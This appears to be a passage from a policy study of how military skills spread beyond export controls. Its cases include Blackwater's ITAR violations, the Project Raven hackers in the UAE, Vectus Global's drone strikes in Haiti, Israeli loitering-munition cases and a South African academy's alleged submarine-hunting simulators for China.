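Erik Prince, who later went into the drone business, founded Blackwater, a private security company that guarded American officials in Iraq and Afghanistan. In its *Proposed Charging Letter* (2010), the U.S. Department of State accused the company, by then renamed Xe Services, of exporting weapons and technical data and providing defense services without authorization. The department counted 288 violations between 2003 and 2009.

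Some of Blackwater's alleged violations involved training. *Blackwater Reaches Deal on U.S. Export Violations* (Risen, 2010) reports that the company gave sniper training to Taiwanese police officers and made unauthorized proposals to train troops in south Sudan. The State Department also said that the company gave unauthorized military training in Colombia in 2005 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Blackwater Provided 'Unauthorized' Training in Colombia*). According to the Portland Press Herald (2010), the alleged violations also included training an Afghan border patrol official who came from Iran.

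These violations were not equally serious. The United States sells arms to Taiwan and was helping to build up Afghanistan's border forces, so it might well have approved much of that training if Blackwater had asked. The Afghan official's birthplace presumably mattered because the United States almost always refuses military help to Iranians. The Sudanese proposals were riskier because Sudan was under US sanctions, which meant that even a detailed offer needed approval.

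According to Dawn, the State Department said that the violations involved no sensitive technology and caused no known harm to national security, and that many happened while Blackwater was supporting US programs abroad. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a government would deal with a company that secretly trained a rival's army.

Federal agencies began investigating Blackwater in early 2007, and the State Department started its inquiry about a year later. In December 2008 the department began refusing the company's new license applications by default, with limited exceptions for work directly supporting a US government contract, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *$42 Million Blackwater Settlement Demonstrates ITAR Enforcement on the Rise* (2010). Because the company earned so much from US government contracts, these exceptions removed much of the policy's effect.

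In August 2010 the company settled for $42 million, including a $30 million cash penalty, according to its lawyers, Holland & Hart (2010). An outside compliance officer started work that November. The company could still win US government contracts. In 2012, under another new name, Academi, it paid a further $7.5 million to end a related criminal case.

### Project Raven

The United Arab Emirates hired Americans for their hacking skills, at first with the US government's permission and later without it. From about 2009, a US company, CyberPoint, trained and supported an Emirati government agency under agreements the State Department had approved. One of its contracts, code-named Raven, involved breaking into devices and accounts to gather intelligence. Many of the Raven team had worked for American intelligence agencies.

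The last license agreement, signed in 2014, prohibited the parties from targeting Americans or passing on what they received without the State Department's consent, according to the statement of facts that the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) attached to its agreement with three of the Americans. A US government agency had to approve any presentation on codebreaking or hacking before the Emiratis saw it. CyberPoint's staff attended regular training on these rules.

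In late 2015 the UAE began moving the contracts to DarkMatter, an Emirati company that lacked the expertise to do the work. DarkMatter hired CyberPoint's managers, including Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, offering them more money. They kept working for the same government, in the same building and at the same terminals. CyberPoint and its lawyers warned them, in writing and in person, that they would now need their own license, but the managers never applied for one.

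Staff of both companies worked side by side for two months. DarkMatter's managers kept using material that the license restricted to CyberPoint, and got CyberPoint employees to discuss the licensed work even though some objected.

By then the UAE had received about six years of licensed training and support, but it still needed the same Americans. The Emiratis may not have learned enough to do the work alone, or they may have found it easier to keep paying people who could. Either way, the license had helped to bring a skilled team into the country, and another employer could hire its members just by offering better pay.

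At DarkMatter the group recruited more people from around the world and gained access to information from thousands of targets. It also bought hacking software from American companies, paying about $750,000 for one item, and built it into a system that could break into phones without any action by their owners. The Emirates used the tool, called Karma, against the iPhones of prominent activists who had criticized the country's human rights record, according to a Reuters story that Fox Business published as *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI*.

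The court papers describe a group of foreigners who did this work for Emirati agencies and alongside Emirati colleagues. They contain much less about how far those colleagues learned to do it themselves, so it is hard to tell how much skill the UAE acquired and how much it only hired.

The case became public because Lori Stroud, a former National Security Agency analyst who had worked on Raven, gave Reuters information for an investigation it published in January 2019. She later said journalism had been the "most significant catalyst" in bringing the matter to light. Other former operatives told Reuters they had believed the work was legal because their superiors promised them the US government had approved it. Baier stayed at DarkMatter until November 2019, ten months after the first story.

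### The agreement with prosecutors

Baier, Adams and Gericke were charged with conspiracy to violate the arms export laws and conspiracy to commit computer and access device fraud. On September 14, 2021, they admitted the facts, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the men kept to the terms for three years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) required Baier to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, a total of $1.685 million. The amounts were based on what DarkMatter and its successors had paid them.

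The restrictions on work were more unusual than the money:

- During the three years, they could not export defense articles or provide defense services. They needed prosecutors' approval for any job that involved practicing or teaching hacking, and the definition of a job extended to paid talks, memoirs and training sessions.
- For life, they could not work for the UAE's military, police or intelligence agencies, or for a private company that supplied hacking services to them. Anyone who broke this rule after the three years would forfeit everything the job paid.
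- For life, they could not seek or hold a US security clearance.

These terms come closer to controlling knowledge than a fine does, because they restrict whom the men can teach. But they cover only three people, and the lifetime ban on foreign customers applies only to the UAE. Now that the three years are over, another government could try to hire them, though the ordinary licensing rules still apply.

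The State Department brought its own case against Baier, which he settled in June 2022 without admitting or denying the charge. The settlement barred him for three years from any transaction under the ITAR. The U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), which became an exhibit in a lawsuit over the hacking, cited two factors against him: he had never disclosed the violation, and the department would have refused a license for some of the work. The department could have fined him up to about $1.27 million but accepted the ban instead. A fine might have added little, because prosecutors had agreed to deduct anything he paid the State Department from the $750,000.

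### New limits on former intelligence staff

When the men joined DarkMatter, US law only required former intelligence staff to report jobs with foreign governments for up to two years after leaving (Federation of American Scientists, *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs*). In March 2022 Congress replaced this rule with restrictions on taking such jobs, which it tightened that December.

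The current law, in Title 50 (*War and National Defense*) of the U.S. Code, covers positions that an agency has singled out for their access to especially sensitive information. For 30 months after leaving such a position, a person may not do security, intelligence or military work for a foreign government, or for a company that a foreign government controls or largely finances. For China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria, the ban is permanent. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to five years. Former staff must report covered jobs every year, with no end date, and a deliberate violation can bring up to five years in prison.

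In *Section 308's Overbroad Restrictions on Post-Intelligence Community Jobs* (2022), Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, thought Congress was right to act but had chosen badly whom and what to restrict. He pointed out that the law leaves out generals and ambassadors who read the same secrets, while it might cover a job at Airbus, which European governments have subsidized. He also worried it might criminalize jobs people had already taken. A note to the statute rules that out by limiting the new restrictions to people who held covered positions on or after the day the law passed.

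The 30-month ban might not have stopped the three men from joining DarkMatter. Gericke had never worked in intelligence. Adams had been at CyberPoint since 2010 and Baier since 2012, so the ban would have expired for both by January 2016. It could have affected their earlier, licensed work for CyberPoint, which also served the Emirati government. The reporting duty looks more useful. If it had applied to Baier and Adams, they would have had to tell their old agencies about DarkMatter in early 2016 or commit a crime.

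### Did the penalties deter anyone?

All of these penalties came years after the first violations.

| Case | First violation | Settlement | Delay | What officials stopped in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loral | April 1996 | January 2002 | Almost 6 years | A third meeting with the Chinese |
| Hughes | 1995, for the Apstar-2 review | March 2003 | About 8 years | The same meeting |
| Blackwater | 2003 | August 2010 | About 7 years | Some new licenses, from December 2008 |
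| Project Raven | January 2016 | September 2021 | Over 5 years | No sign that officials halted the work before it ended |

In all three cases, the know-how had spread long before anyone paid a penalty. Kovac acted within a day or so of reading about Loral's report, but the Chinese already had it.

Fines alone were a weak deterrent for the men at DarkMatter. If someone earns $700,000 from unlicensed work and has a one-in-three chance of being caught and fined the same amount, the expected fine is about $233,000, which leaves an average gain of about $467,000. A fine equal to the earnings removes the incentive only if detection is certain. Legal bills, lost clearances and the threat of prison probably deter most people more than the fine does, but Baier went ahead despite a written warning from lawyers.

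Companies that could lose their licenses may respond better to enforcement. CyberPoint trained its staff in the rules and warned them when they left, and nothing in the court papers suggests it was willing to continue without a license. Loral's executives knew they should ask the State Department but had no reliable way to make sure anyone did. Outside compliance officers are a sensible remedy for that kind of failure, but they would not stop someone like Baier.

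Big companies have continued to break the rules. In February 2024 Boeing settled again, for $51 million over 199 violations, including unauthorized exports to China and Russia, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *State Department Fines Boeing $51 Million for US Export Control Violations*. Later that year the defense company RTX settled 750 alleged violations for $200 million, half of which it could spend on compliance. These settlements do not prove that the earlier penalties failed, because Boeing had reported its own violations, and a company that looks harder for mistakes will find more of them.

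In the Loral and Raven cases, outsiders or insiders who went to the press exposed conduct that the companies had not disclosed. Loral came forward only after Kovac called, and Baier never did. Blackwater was already under federal investigation more than three years before it settled. These cases may exaggerate the importance of outside discovery, because the State Department closes most voluntary disclosures without a penalty, and those rarely make the news.

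The record leaves out cases that nobody discovered, which are probably unlike the ones it includes. Loral's review involved insurers, several companies and a trade newspaper, and Raven had dozens of staff, one of whom objected strongly enough to talk. A retired officer who advises a foreign army alone has no colleagues to report him and no product for customs to find. Counting settlements therefore cannot show how often Americans give unlicensed training, or whether they do it less than they did in 1996.

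## Private firms selling drone skills: Haiti and Israel

A government that lacks drone crews can also hire a private firm. If the firm flies the drones itself, the client loses both the strikes and the pilots' skill when the contract ends. If the firm trains local crews, the client keeps them, although their knowledge goes out of date quickly without further training. If the firm designs a weapon, it can leave behind drawings, tools and perhaps a production line, which may stay useful for years if the client has engineers who understand them. Many contracts mix these services and few are public, so outsiders often can't tell how much skill the client has kept.

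### Vectus Global in Haiti

Armed gangs hold large parts of Port-au-Prince, Haiti's capital. A Kenyan-led mission with UN backing reached only about 40 percent of its planned 2,500 troops before it left in early 2026, according to *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince's security firm* (Morland, 2026). While that mission was struggling, the Haitian government hired Vectus Global, a company owned by Erik Prince, whose earlier firm, Blackwater, had settled US charges that included unlicensed training. Foreign contractors have been attacking the gangs with explosive FPV drones since March 1, 2025, according to *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (Il Post, 2026).

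Neither Haiti nor Vectus has published their contract. Its terms and price were still unknown in June 2025, according to The Irish Times' *A desperate Haiti turns to Erik Prince, Trump ally* (2025). *Haiti's Vectus Gamble*, a law review article, describes two reported agreements: a one-year security contract for joint operations, drones and training support, and a ten-year framework. According to SOFX, Prince said that Vectus would eventually help collect import taxes on the Dominican border, but he would not say what Haiti was paying. In August 2025 the company was about to send nearly 200 people from various countries, according to *Gang violence in Haiti is so bad the government is hiring 200* (Coto, 2025).

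### Who flies and who learns

The drones belong to a unit called the Task Force, which answers to Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé. It consists of Haitian police officers and members of a foreign military company, according to Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026), a UN News report. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that the unit is outside the normal oversight of the national police.

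Accounts differ on who flies the drones. Il Post attributes the strikes to the contractors, who work with some Haitian police. Human Rights Watch describes Haitian forces carrying out the strikes with support from Vectus. The US ambassador said that Haiti had contracted for quadcopter drones and "experienced fighters", according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*, which sounds more like hiring pilots than trainers. Amnesty International's *Haiti* called on the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework. Most likely, foreigners do most of the flying and some Haitians have learned to help, but nobody has published a breakdown.

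The evidence of training is even weaker. Militarnyi's *American Vectus Global PMC Replaces Haiti's Army and Police* says that Vectus has trained Haitian forces and coordinated strikes, but it relies on another outlet for this and does not say how many people were trained. In August 2025 an explosive drone accidentally went off at a police SWAT base and killed two officers (Reuters, 2026). Haitian police were therefore at least working near armed drones within six months, though the accident suggests they had not mastered handling them.

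Haiti would also struggle to release people for a long course. The police have about 10,000 active officers for more than 12 million people, and the authorities have cut basic training from seven months to less than four, according to a Haitian Times article republished in *Bullets Flying in every Direction in Haiti* (Carroll, 2026). Sledyuk, the Ukrainian drone instructor, wanted five months just to train an interceptor pilot. Striking a building from a quadcopter is easier than intercepting a Shahed, but people still have to choose the right building, maintain the aircraft and handle the explosives.

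### The casualty counts

Human Rights Watch counted 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations between March 2025 and January 2026. It reported that 60 of the dead, including 17 children, were not members of criminal groups. Another 738 people were injured, at least 49 of whom were not gang members. Attacks rose from 29 in August through October 2025 to 57 between November and late January.

The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that drones had killed at least 559 people by mid-September 2025 and that most of the strikes were probably unlawful, according to the Miami Herald. If this count and the later one are both roughly right, the monthly death toll nearly doubled that autumn.

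The death toll per drone in Haiti is probably much lower than Il Post's figure of almost nine, which is far more than is usual in Ukraine. Il Post divides the deaths reported by Human Rights Watch by the number of operations, but an operation can involve many drones. *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) reports that the Task Force had carried out more than 2,000 strikes by October 2026.

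BINUH, the UN's office in Haiti, publishes quarterly figures for people outside the gangs:

| Quarter | Killed or injured by drones | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | At least 39 | Some, number not given |
| October–December 2025 | At least 32, including victims of a helicopter | 2 |
| January–March 2026 | 69 | 5 |
| April–June 2026 | 9 | 6 |
| July–September 2026 | At least 14 | At least 2 |

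The 2025 figures come from BINUH's *Gang violence in Haiti continues to spread beyond the capital* and *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026). The figures for the first half of 2026 come from BINUH's May press release, *Haiti* (2026), and its August release. The last row comes from Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), which does not explicitly say that all 14 were outside the gangs.

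The numbers fell sharply after March. Colonel Justin Gorkowski, a Pentagon official who helps oversee US support for the UN-backed force in Haiti, told Congress in July that the strikes were becoming more "discriminant", Morland reported. He may be right, but the gangs have also left some of the central neighborhoods the Task Force used to hit most often, and Il Post says the strikes have slowed. Security operations harmed at least 95 people outside the gangs between April and June 2026, nine of them in drone strikes.

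All these figures depend on who counts as a gang member. UNICEF estimates that between 30 and 50 percent of gang members are minors, according to Paton Walsh and Hu, and gangs recruit many of them by force. A 14-year-old forced to stand guard may count as a gang member when a drone kills him. Relatives of the dead and members of the gangs told Il Post that the strikes had killed hundreds of civilians. The gangs have a motive to say so, but the families' accounts are a reason to treat the figure of 60 as a minimum.

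Marta Hurtado, a UN human rights spokesperson, said that some of the company's operations "could be described as targeted killings" (United Nations, *OHCHR / Haiti Gang Violence*). Police may normally use lethal force only against an immediate threat, so it matters legally whether a strike hits a gunman attacking a patrol or someone on a target list.

### A license without oversight

This time Prince's company, Vectus, had a State Department license for its work in Haiti, JURIST reported. The license's conditions are not public. In August 2025 the department nevertheless said that the US government had no involvement with the contractor and did not oversee it. In July 2026 an official again said, this time to Reuters, that the government did not oversee Vectus, and that Americans working for it in Haiti did not have to disclose their activities.

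These statements are compatible, because a license settles in advance whether Americans may provide a service and does not mean that an official supervises the flights. But they make the license look like a weak control. Michael Kozak, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the United States relied on human rights organizations for casualty reports. The government could have made regular reports on civilian deaths a condition of the license.

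The US government has since begun working more closely with the operation. Gorkowski told the July hearing that his side already coordinated informally with Vectus and the Task Force "at all levels of command", and that a Task Force officer would join the joint operations center the following week. The Gang Suppression Force, the UN-backed successor to the Kenyan-led mission, had said that month that it coordinated only with Haiti's police and armed forces.

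### Haiti in late 2026

The drones have helped hold the gangs back. UN experts concluded that strikes, police operations and self-defense groups had together slowed the gangs' advance in the capital, and that gang leaders had become more cautious, according to AFP (2026). Prince said the police used to lose a truck every week and no longer do. But he had also promised to open the road from Cap-Haïtien to the capital within a year, and gang checkpoints still blocked it after eighteen months. Violence has spread in the countryside, and gang members whom the police had driven out of Bel Air and La Saline gradually regained a foothold there.

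About 200 contractors were still in Haiti in November 2026, well over a year after a one-year deal was announced. A clergyman who has lived there for many years told Il Post that drones had helped the police take a strategic checkpoint near Kenscoff, south of the capital. He doubted that the police and soldiers had enough people to hold the neighborhoods they had recently taken, and more drone pilots, Haitian or foreign, would not solve that problem.

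El Salvador sent troops with their own explosive drones at the end of October, and three of its soldiers died while handling one. The Gang Suppression Force says it flies only reconnaissance drones. If Vectus left now, Haiti would probably keep some officers who have worked beside the company's pilots for months, and it could ask the Salvadorans to take over some of the strikes. There is no public sign of a Haitian school that could train replacements.

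### Israel's 2007 export law

Israel regulates its drone experts more strictly than most arms-exporting countries do, under a law that grew out of a dispute with the United States over a drone. In the 1990s Israel sold China the Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars. When Israeli industry began work on China's Harpys in 2004, the United States objected and cut back some defense cooperation. Israel promised tighter controls in 2005, and its parliament passed the Defense Export Control Law in 2007.

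Israel's defense export law covers equipment, know-how and services. Know-how includes the information needed to develop, make or use a weapon, and knowledge of how armed forces organize, fight and train. Services include instruction and advice on the same subjects. An Israeli who teaches a foreign army drone tactics therefore needs permission from the Defense Ministry even if no Israeli weapon is involved, much as an American needs it from the State Department. Israel also requires sellers to get a license before they start marketing, whereas US rules generally require this only for the most restricted countries.

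### The Aeronautics demonstration

In August 2017 the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported a complaint to the Defense Ministry about Aeronautics, an Israeli drone manufacturer. A company team had gone to Azerbaijan to complete a sale of the Orbiter 1K, a small loitering munition. According to the complaint, the Azerbaijanis asked the team to demonstrate it on an Armenian military position. The two Israeli operators refused, so two higher-ranking representatives flew the drones themselves and missed. Armenia had reported a drone attack in July that lightly wounded two soldiers.

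Aeronautics denied the allegation. It said that it never carried out demonstrations against live targets and that only the customer used its products in operations.

If the complaint is accurate, the customer asked foreign civilians to carry out an attack in its own conflict as a sales demonstration, and the company agreed in order to win a contract. The managers reportedly missed. They presumably knew the product well but were apparently not practiced pilots, and the people who were had declined to carry out the attack.

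Within weeks, the ministry suspended the company's permission to export the Orbiter 1K to the customer, a deal that Aeronautics valued at about $20 million. It later restored the permission. Prosecutors told the company in 2018 that they were considering criminal charges, and at the end of 2021 they announced that they would prosecute Aeronautics and several people connected with it on charges including breaches of the export law. Little public information is available about what followed, partly because courts restricted what the press could report.

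Azerbaijan did not depend on the two managers, since it already had a joint venture with Aeronautics to produce drones locally. It used Israeli loitering munitions on a large scale in its 2020 war with Armenian forces.

### The 2021 loitering munition case

In February 2021 Israel's internal security service, the Shin Bet, announced that it had investigated more than twenty Israelis for designing, making, testing and illegally selling loitering munitions to an Asian state. Some had worked in the defense industry. The Shin Bet said the suspects had received instructions from people linked to the Asian state, had been given large sums of money and other benefits, and had hidden the customer's identity. A court order kept the country's name out of the press.

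The suspected offenses included harming national security, breaking the export law and money laundering. In December 2021 prosecutors announced that they intended to charge a smaller group and several companies. Almost everything public about the case comes from the accusers, and secrecy limits what the accused can say. The allegations remain unproven, and the public record is no clearer about the outcome than in the Aeronautics case.

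According to the Shin Bet, the customer ordered a weapon from people who knew how to develop one. This could be more useful to a state than buying finished munitions, because the state could ask for changes and perhaps learn why the designers made each choice. But no public statement shows that the customer's own engineers learned enough to continue without the Israelis, and the customer may only have received a batch of weapons.

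### Why a strict law still leaves gaps

Most Israeli Jews serve in the military, and every year its drone, electronic warfare and intelligence units discharge people whose skills foreign armies want. The law covers all of them, but the ministry deals mainly with those who apply for a license.

The two cases show that a company is much easier to control than a group working in secret. Aeronautics needed the ministry's approval for its next sale, so officials could hurt it by suspending one permit, long before any trial. The suspects in the 2021 case had allegedly never asked for permission, and a security service had to find them. Israel approves many defense exports, so a veteran with an acceptable customer can usually sell lawfully. People who avoid licensing are therefore more likely to have a customer the ministry would refuse.

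The two prosecutions do not show that the law fails, since a country with weaker rules might have had no offense to charge. But like the American settlements, they include only cases that were discovered. If the two operators did refuse, as reported, they may have acted more from conscience than because of the export law.

### Volunteers who take their skills elsewhere

Foreigners can also learn drone skills by enlisting. In July 2025 the newsletter Intelligence Online reported that Mexico's intelligence service had warned Ukraine about volunteers joining its foreign units to learn FPV flying for drug cartels, and that Ukrainian security services were investigating. One volunteer, call sign Águila-7, was reportedly a former member of Mexico's special forces who had used Salvadoran papers. The report also mentioned Colombians with links to armed groups.

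The claim deserves some caution because it rests on unnamed officials and one specialist newsletter. Most later coverage repeated the newsletter's report without adding independent evidence. A volunteer with a criminal past may also have come for the pay, or to get away from his old employers. To confirm the account, investigators would need to link a particular person's training in Ukraine to a later attack or a training camp at home.

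Criminal groups in Latin America could plausibly gain drone skills from people who fought in Ukraine. Ukraine has recruited many Colombian veterans, and these groups have money to hire them. But Mexican cartels were already dropping explosives from drones around 2020, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the spread of cartel drones is not evidence of training there. Volunteers returning from Ukraine could add experience with fast FPV drones and jamming.

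Haiti's gangs have had a strong motive to acquire drone skills because they have been the targets of FPV drones since March 2025. Yet Human Rights Watch found no evidence that they made significant use of drones themselves in the period to January 2026. People attacked by drones seem to learn to hide from them more readily than they learn to fly them.

Export licensing was not designed for foreign volunteers. Ukraine needs them to fight, so it has every reason to train them well as pilots, and they take that skill with them when they leave. Ukraine can check recruits' identities with their home governments before assigning them to drone units, which might have caught a man with false papers. That check would not stop someone who arrived with a clean record and received an offer only after returning home.

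## The Test Flying Academy of South Africa and its simulators

The Test Flying Academy of South Africa has hired former Western military pilots for years, and US prosecutors allege that it also built submarine-hunting simulators for China's navy. A company can spread military skills further than one pilot teaching in person, because it can employ dozens of pilots and build part of what they know into simulators that it ships to customers.

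### A flight school with Chinese customers

The academy opened in 2003 with South African government support to promote cooperation with China, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Forfeiture Action Against Two Anti-Submarine Warfare Crew Trainers*. It is based near Oudtshoorn in the Western Cape and has also worked from sites in China. It mainly trains test pilots, who fly new or modified aircraft to find their limits, and the engineers who work with them. On its website, the academy described training Chinese military pilots to NATO standards.

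South African authorities long treated the academy as an ordinary business. It is registered with the national arms control committee, and in 2021 the civil aviation regulator hired it to supply test pilots for two years, according to Times Aerospace's *Test Flying Academy of South Africa signs agreement*. By July 2024 the regulator and the academy were fighting each other in court, and reporters had heard that the academy might lose its license, according to Daily Maverick's *US and allies target SA flying school for its links to China*.

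The academy became widely known in October 2022, when British newspapers reported that former Royal Air Force pilots were training Chinese pilots. The academy replied that its British tutors had been in touch with the Ministry of Defence since 2013 and that nobody had objected, according to AFM.aero's *Test Flying Academy of South Africa Releases Statement Regarding Circulating Media Reports* (2022). The ministry said at the time that the recruitment and training broke no current law. Parliament then passed the National Security Act 2023, which allowed prosecutions for some of this work, and the academy says it decided to stop employing British nationals.

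The academy's main defense is that all its teaching material is unclassified and comes from open sources or from the clients. That may well be true, but much of an instructor's skill is tacit, so the academy could have given China a good deal of know-how without revealing any secrets.

The academy also complains that Washington has singled it out, since American schools trained more than 14,000 Chinese pilots between 2010 and 2021. Its chairperson, Jean Rossouw, told the Oudtshoorn Courant that all these students came from the same Chinese airlines and universities as the academy's own. The comparison is fair for airline cadets, but Washington objects to the academy's military customers.

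Good instructors could not make up for some students' lack of preparation. In March 2021 Rossouw told Chinese military representatives and AVIC, the state aircraft maker, that a number of their students were "seriously under-qualified and underprepared", according to emails that the Wall Street Journal obtained and Pao quotes.

### Project Elgar

On January 15, 2026, prosecutors in Washington asked a court to let the government keep two shipping containers that the academy had sent toward China. The US Department of Justice's *United States' Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2026) describes each as a mobile classroom for training Chinese crews to hunt submarines and use airborne radar. The claims below are allegations, which the academy disputes.

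The academy began exploring the project, which it called Elgar, in early 2019. One person involved told another to think of "something like the Boeing P-8 Poseidon". The P-8 is the US Navy's main submarine-hunting aircraft. Its crew sit at consoles and search with radar, cameras and sonobuoys, which are floating sonar devices that the aircraft drops into the sea. Project team members wrote of the customer's "fixation" with the P-8.

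The team started with ordinary products. In 2019 it paid an American developer $750 for a flight simulator. From April 2022 it made eight purchases of another American program, which cost between $9.95 and $350 each and just under $1,000 in total. It studied publicly available photographs of the P-8's cabin and worked out how to fit twelve consoles into a 40-foot container.

It then hired freelance programmers in Italy, Namibia, South Africa and the United States to simulate the sensors. They modelled the sound of ships' propellers, which sonar operators use to tell one type of ship from another, and the radar image of a submarine at different depths. By 2023 the simulated targets included an American Ohio-class submarine, American aircraft carriers and Chinese destroyers. A screenshot from 2024 showed a US Navy cruiser labelled "hostile".

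The team included former NATO aviators with anti-submarine training. In May 2023 it also took on an instructor with a background in maritime patrol, who planned to practice on the simulators before the Chinese came to inspect the equipment. The visitors were to be ten people in uniform, mostly engineers, and two managers, one from China's flight test center. They came partly to learn to use the simulators and partly to decide whether to accept them, although one employee called the visitors "military tourists".

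The academy did not trust its customer. An employee told the project team not to give the visitors the source code or manuals until the payment had arrived, because the academy would otherwise lose its leverage.

Programmers finished the software in April 2024. The containers left South Africa on a Chinese state-owned ship about September 29, with paperwork describing them as "converted into classrooms". The ship reached Singapore about October 27, where US authorities seized the containers, though the academy's report dates the seizure to November. State Department officials had searched their files for a license on October 25, so investigators were evidently waiting for the ship.

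### The academy's answer and the court case

The academy "strenuously rejects" the allegations, according to Breaking Defense's *US reveals seizure of purported anti-submarine mission trainers en route to China* (2026). It says the containers were basic classrooms for teaching crews to work together, it used only public and commercially licensed material, and the appropriate authorities had vetted the shipment. The Justice Department found that the academy had applied to the South African government in November 2023 for a permit to market the trainers. The application openly mentioned anti-submarine warfare, but prosecutors do not say whether officials granted the permit.

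The academy also published a 2025 inquiry that it calls independent. The unnamed investigators found desks and ordinary Windows computers in the containers, and no evidence of illegal software or export violations. They said somebody had removed the "project-specific software" before shipment and that the American claims seemed to rest on old backup data, according to The Citizen's *US accuses SA company of smuggling military technology in containers*. Janes, the defense publisher, reported that the academy itself described the document as a private internal report (Barton 2026, *US files forfeiture action for aircrew training equipment seized en route*). The document is therefore useful for understanding the academy's position but is weak evidence of its innocence.

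Both accounts say that someone had removed the American simulator program, but the Justice Department found files left behind with names such as "ASWLauncher" and "USAircraftCarrier.obj". Removing the program before the computer travelled would not have stopped the academy from sending the customer a copy separately. Nobody has said publicly whether it did.

Prosecutors have a simpler case on the commercial software than on military secrets. The academy was on the Entity List from June 2023, so sending it American software required a license, and nobody had one. To show that the simulators violated the ITAR, the government relies mainly on its claim that the team added controlled technical data about the P-8. The sources its complaint describes most clearly are public photographs and demonstration videos, which would not normally count as controlled. Prosecutors may have better evidence.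 An American programmer who knowingly helped build a trainer for a foreign military could also have needed a license even if everything in it was public.

The defendants in the case are the containers. Prosecutors must show that the law allows the government to keep them, and anyone with an interest in them can contest this. If nobody does, the government can win by default without a judge testing the evidence. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. South Africa's foreign ministry called the American claims "misdirected" because they concerned a private company, according to Paoli's *DIRCO says US ‘misdirected’ in Chinese army simulator claims*.

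### What a simulator can carry

A veteran of submarine hunting knows which sounds matter, how a faint contact looks on a screen and what crews usually get wrong. When a veteran helps build a simulator, some of this knowledge goes into its settings and exercises. Students can then repeat the same hunt many times without the veteran present. The customer can also copy the software into more simulator containers for little more than the cost of the computers.

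Submarine hunting suits simulator training because crews rarely meet a real enemy submarine. A document from the academy's project described the work as "a fragile and perishable skill" and noted that every student would find a submarine in the simulator.

But a simulator is only as accurate as its makers' knowledge. If they guessed wrong about how an American submarine sounds, their students may do worse at sea than students who know they have never heard one. Real recordings of submarines are among the navy's most closely guarded secrets, and prosecutors do not allege that the team had any. Alex Luck, an Australian naval analyst, told Breaking Defense that it was unclear how much China would have learned about the P-8. Collin Koh, a maritime specialist in Singapore, thought the trainers could also have helped Chinese submarine and warship crews work out how to avoid the aircraft.

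Software is also poor at explaining mistakes. It can record that a crew lost the submarine after nine minutes, but someone experienced has to tell them they dropped the sonobuoys in the wrong place because they trusted an old position. The academy seems to have understood this, since it hired an instructor to go with the simulators.

### How well simulator skill carries over

Researchers have measured the value of simulators since long before drones. In an experiment that Povenmire and Roscoe published in 1973, student pilots at the University of Illinois spent zero, three, seven or eleven hours in a simple ground trainer and then learned to fly a light aircraft. The researchers counted how many hours in the air each group needed to pass the final flight test. Their measure, the transfer effectiveness ratio, is

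(flight hours needed without the simulator − flight hours needed with it) ÷ hours spent in the simulator.

| Hours in the simulator | Flight hours needed, rounded | Flight hours saved per simulator hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | – |
| 3 | 40 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 39 | 1.0 |
| 11 | 38 | 0.7 |

The first three simulator hours saved about five hours of flying, and the last four saved less than one. Simulator time is so much cheaper than flying that the later hours can still be worth buying, but a school cannot replace the aircraft with more simulator time.

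Hays and colleagues pooled 26 experiments on military flight simulators in 1992. Jet pilots who trained in both simulators and aircraft did better than those who trained only in aircraft in more than 90% of comparisons. For jets, simulators that moved had no general advantage over fixed ones. So a cheap, fixed simulator can teach a lot, at least for tasks that depend mainly on instruments and procedures.

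These studies are about pilots in cockpits. A P-8 console operator works at a screen that a containerized simulator can imitate closely, which should help the skill carry over if the simulated signals are realistic.

### Twenty-dollar drone simulators

FPV pilots also fly real drones by watching a screen. Hobby drone-racing simulators such as Liftoff and VelociDrone cost about $20, and beginners can plug in the same hand controller they would use to fly a real drone. Ukrainian schools use programs like these to teach steering before students touch a drone. Ukrainian developers have also built military versions, including the free one that added interceptor drones in August 2026.

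Much of the appeal of simulators is that crashing in them costs nothing. If a beginner crashes fifty times while learning to hover and turn, those crashes could destroy $20,000 worth of real drones at $400 each. The simulator program and a controller cost perhaps $100 together, and the next student can use them too.

The academy needed people who knew submarine hunting to make its simulator useful. A hobby drone simulator needs only the physics of a small aircraft, which are publicly known, so it carries very little military know-how. A student who has mastered it can fly through a gap in a fence but has not learned when to launch or how to find a camouflaged gun. Military versions can add wind, the weight of a warhead and a video feed that breaks up near the ground. Somebody with recent experience has to keep those details up to date, especially the simulated jamming, or students will train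 for outdated conditions.

The evidence on how well FPV simulators work comes mostly from instructors, who see their students improve but rarely have a comparison group. But schools do not treat simulators as a substitute for flying, and the Russian soldiers on the Chinese course at Yibin also went on from simulators to real drones.

### Why the software is hard to control

The academy's purchases show how hard it can be for a seller to identify the real buyer. According to the Justice Department, the team paid for the second American program by credit card and named another company, Vanand, as the buyer. The team had used that name since 2022, before the academy was on any list, so it probably did not adopt the name to get around the restrictions. Even so, a seller who checked the Entity List in 2023 would not have found the customer.

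The unmodified program was in the lowest category of the EAR, which mostly covers ordinary goods that need no license for most destinations. Some of the seller's military add-ons, such as a detailed F-16 fighter, fall under the ITAR, but a competent programmer who knows an aircraft can write such an add-on without the seller. In the government's view, the academy's copy became a controlled military item when the team added P-8 data, long after the sale and in several countries at once.

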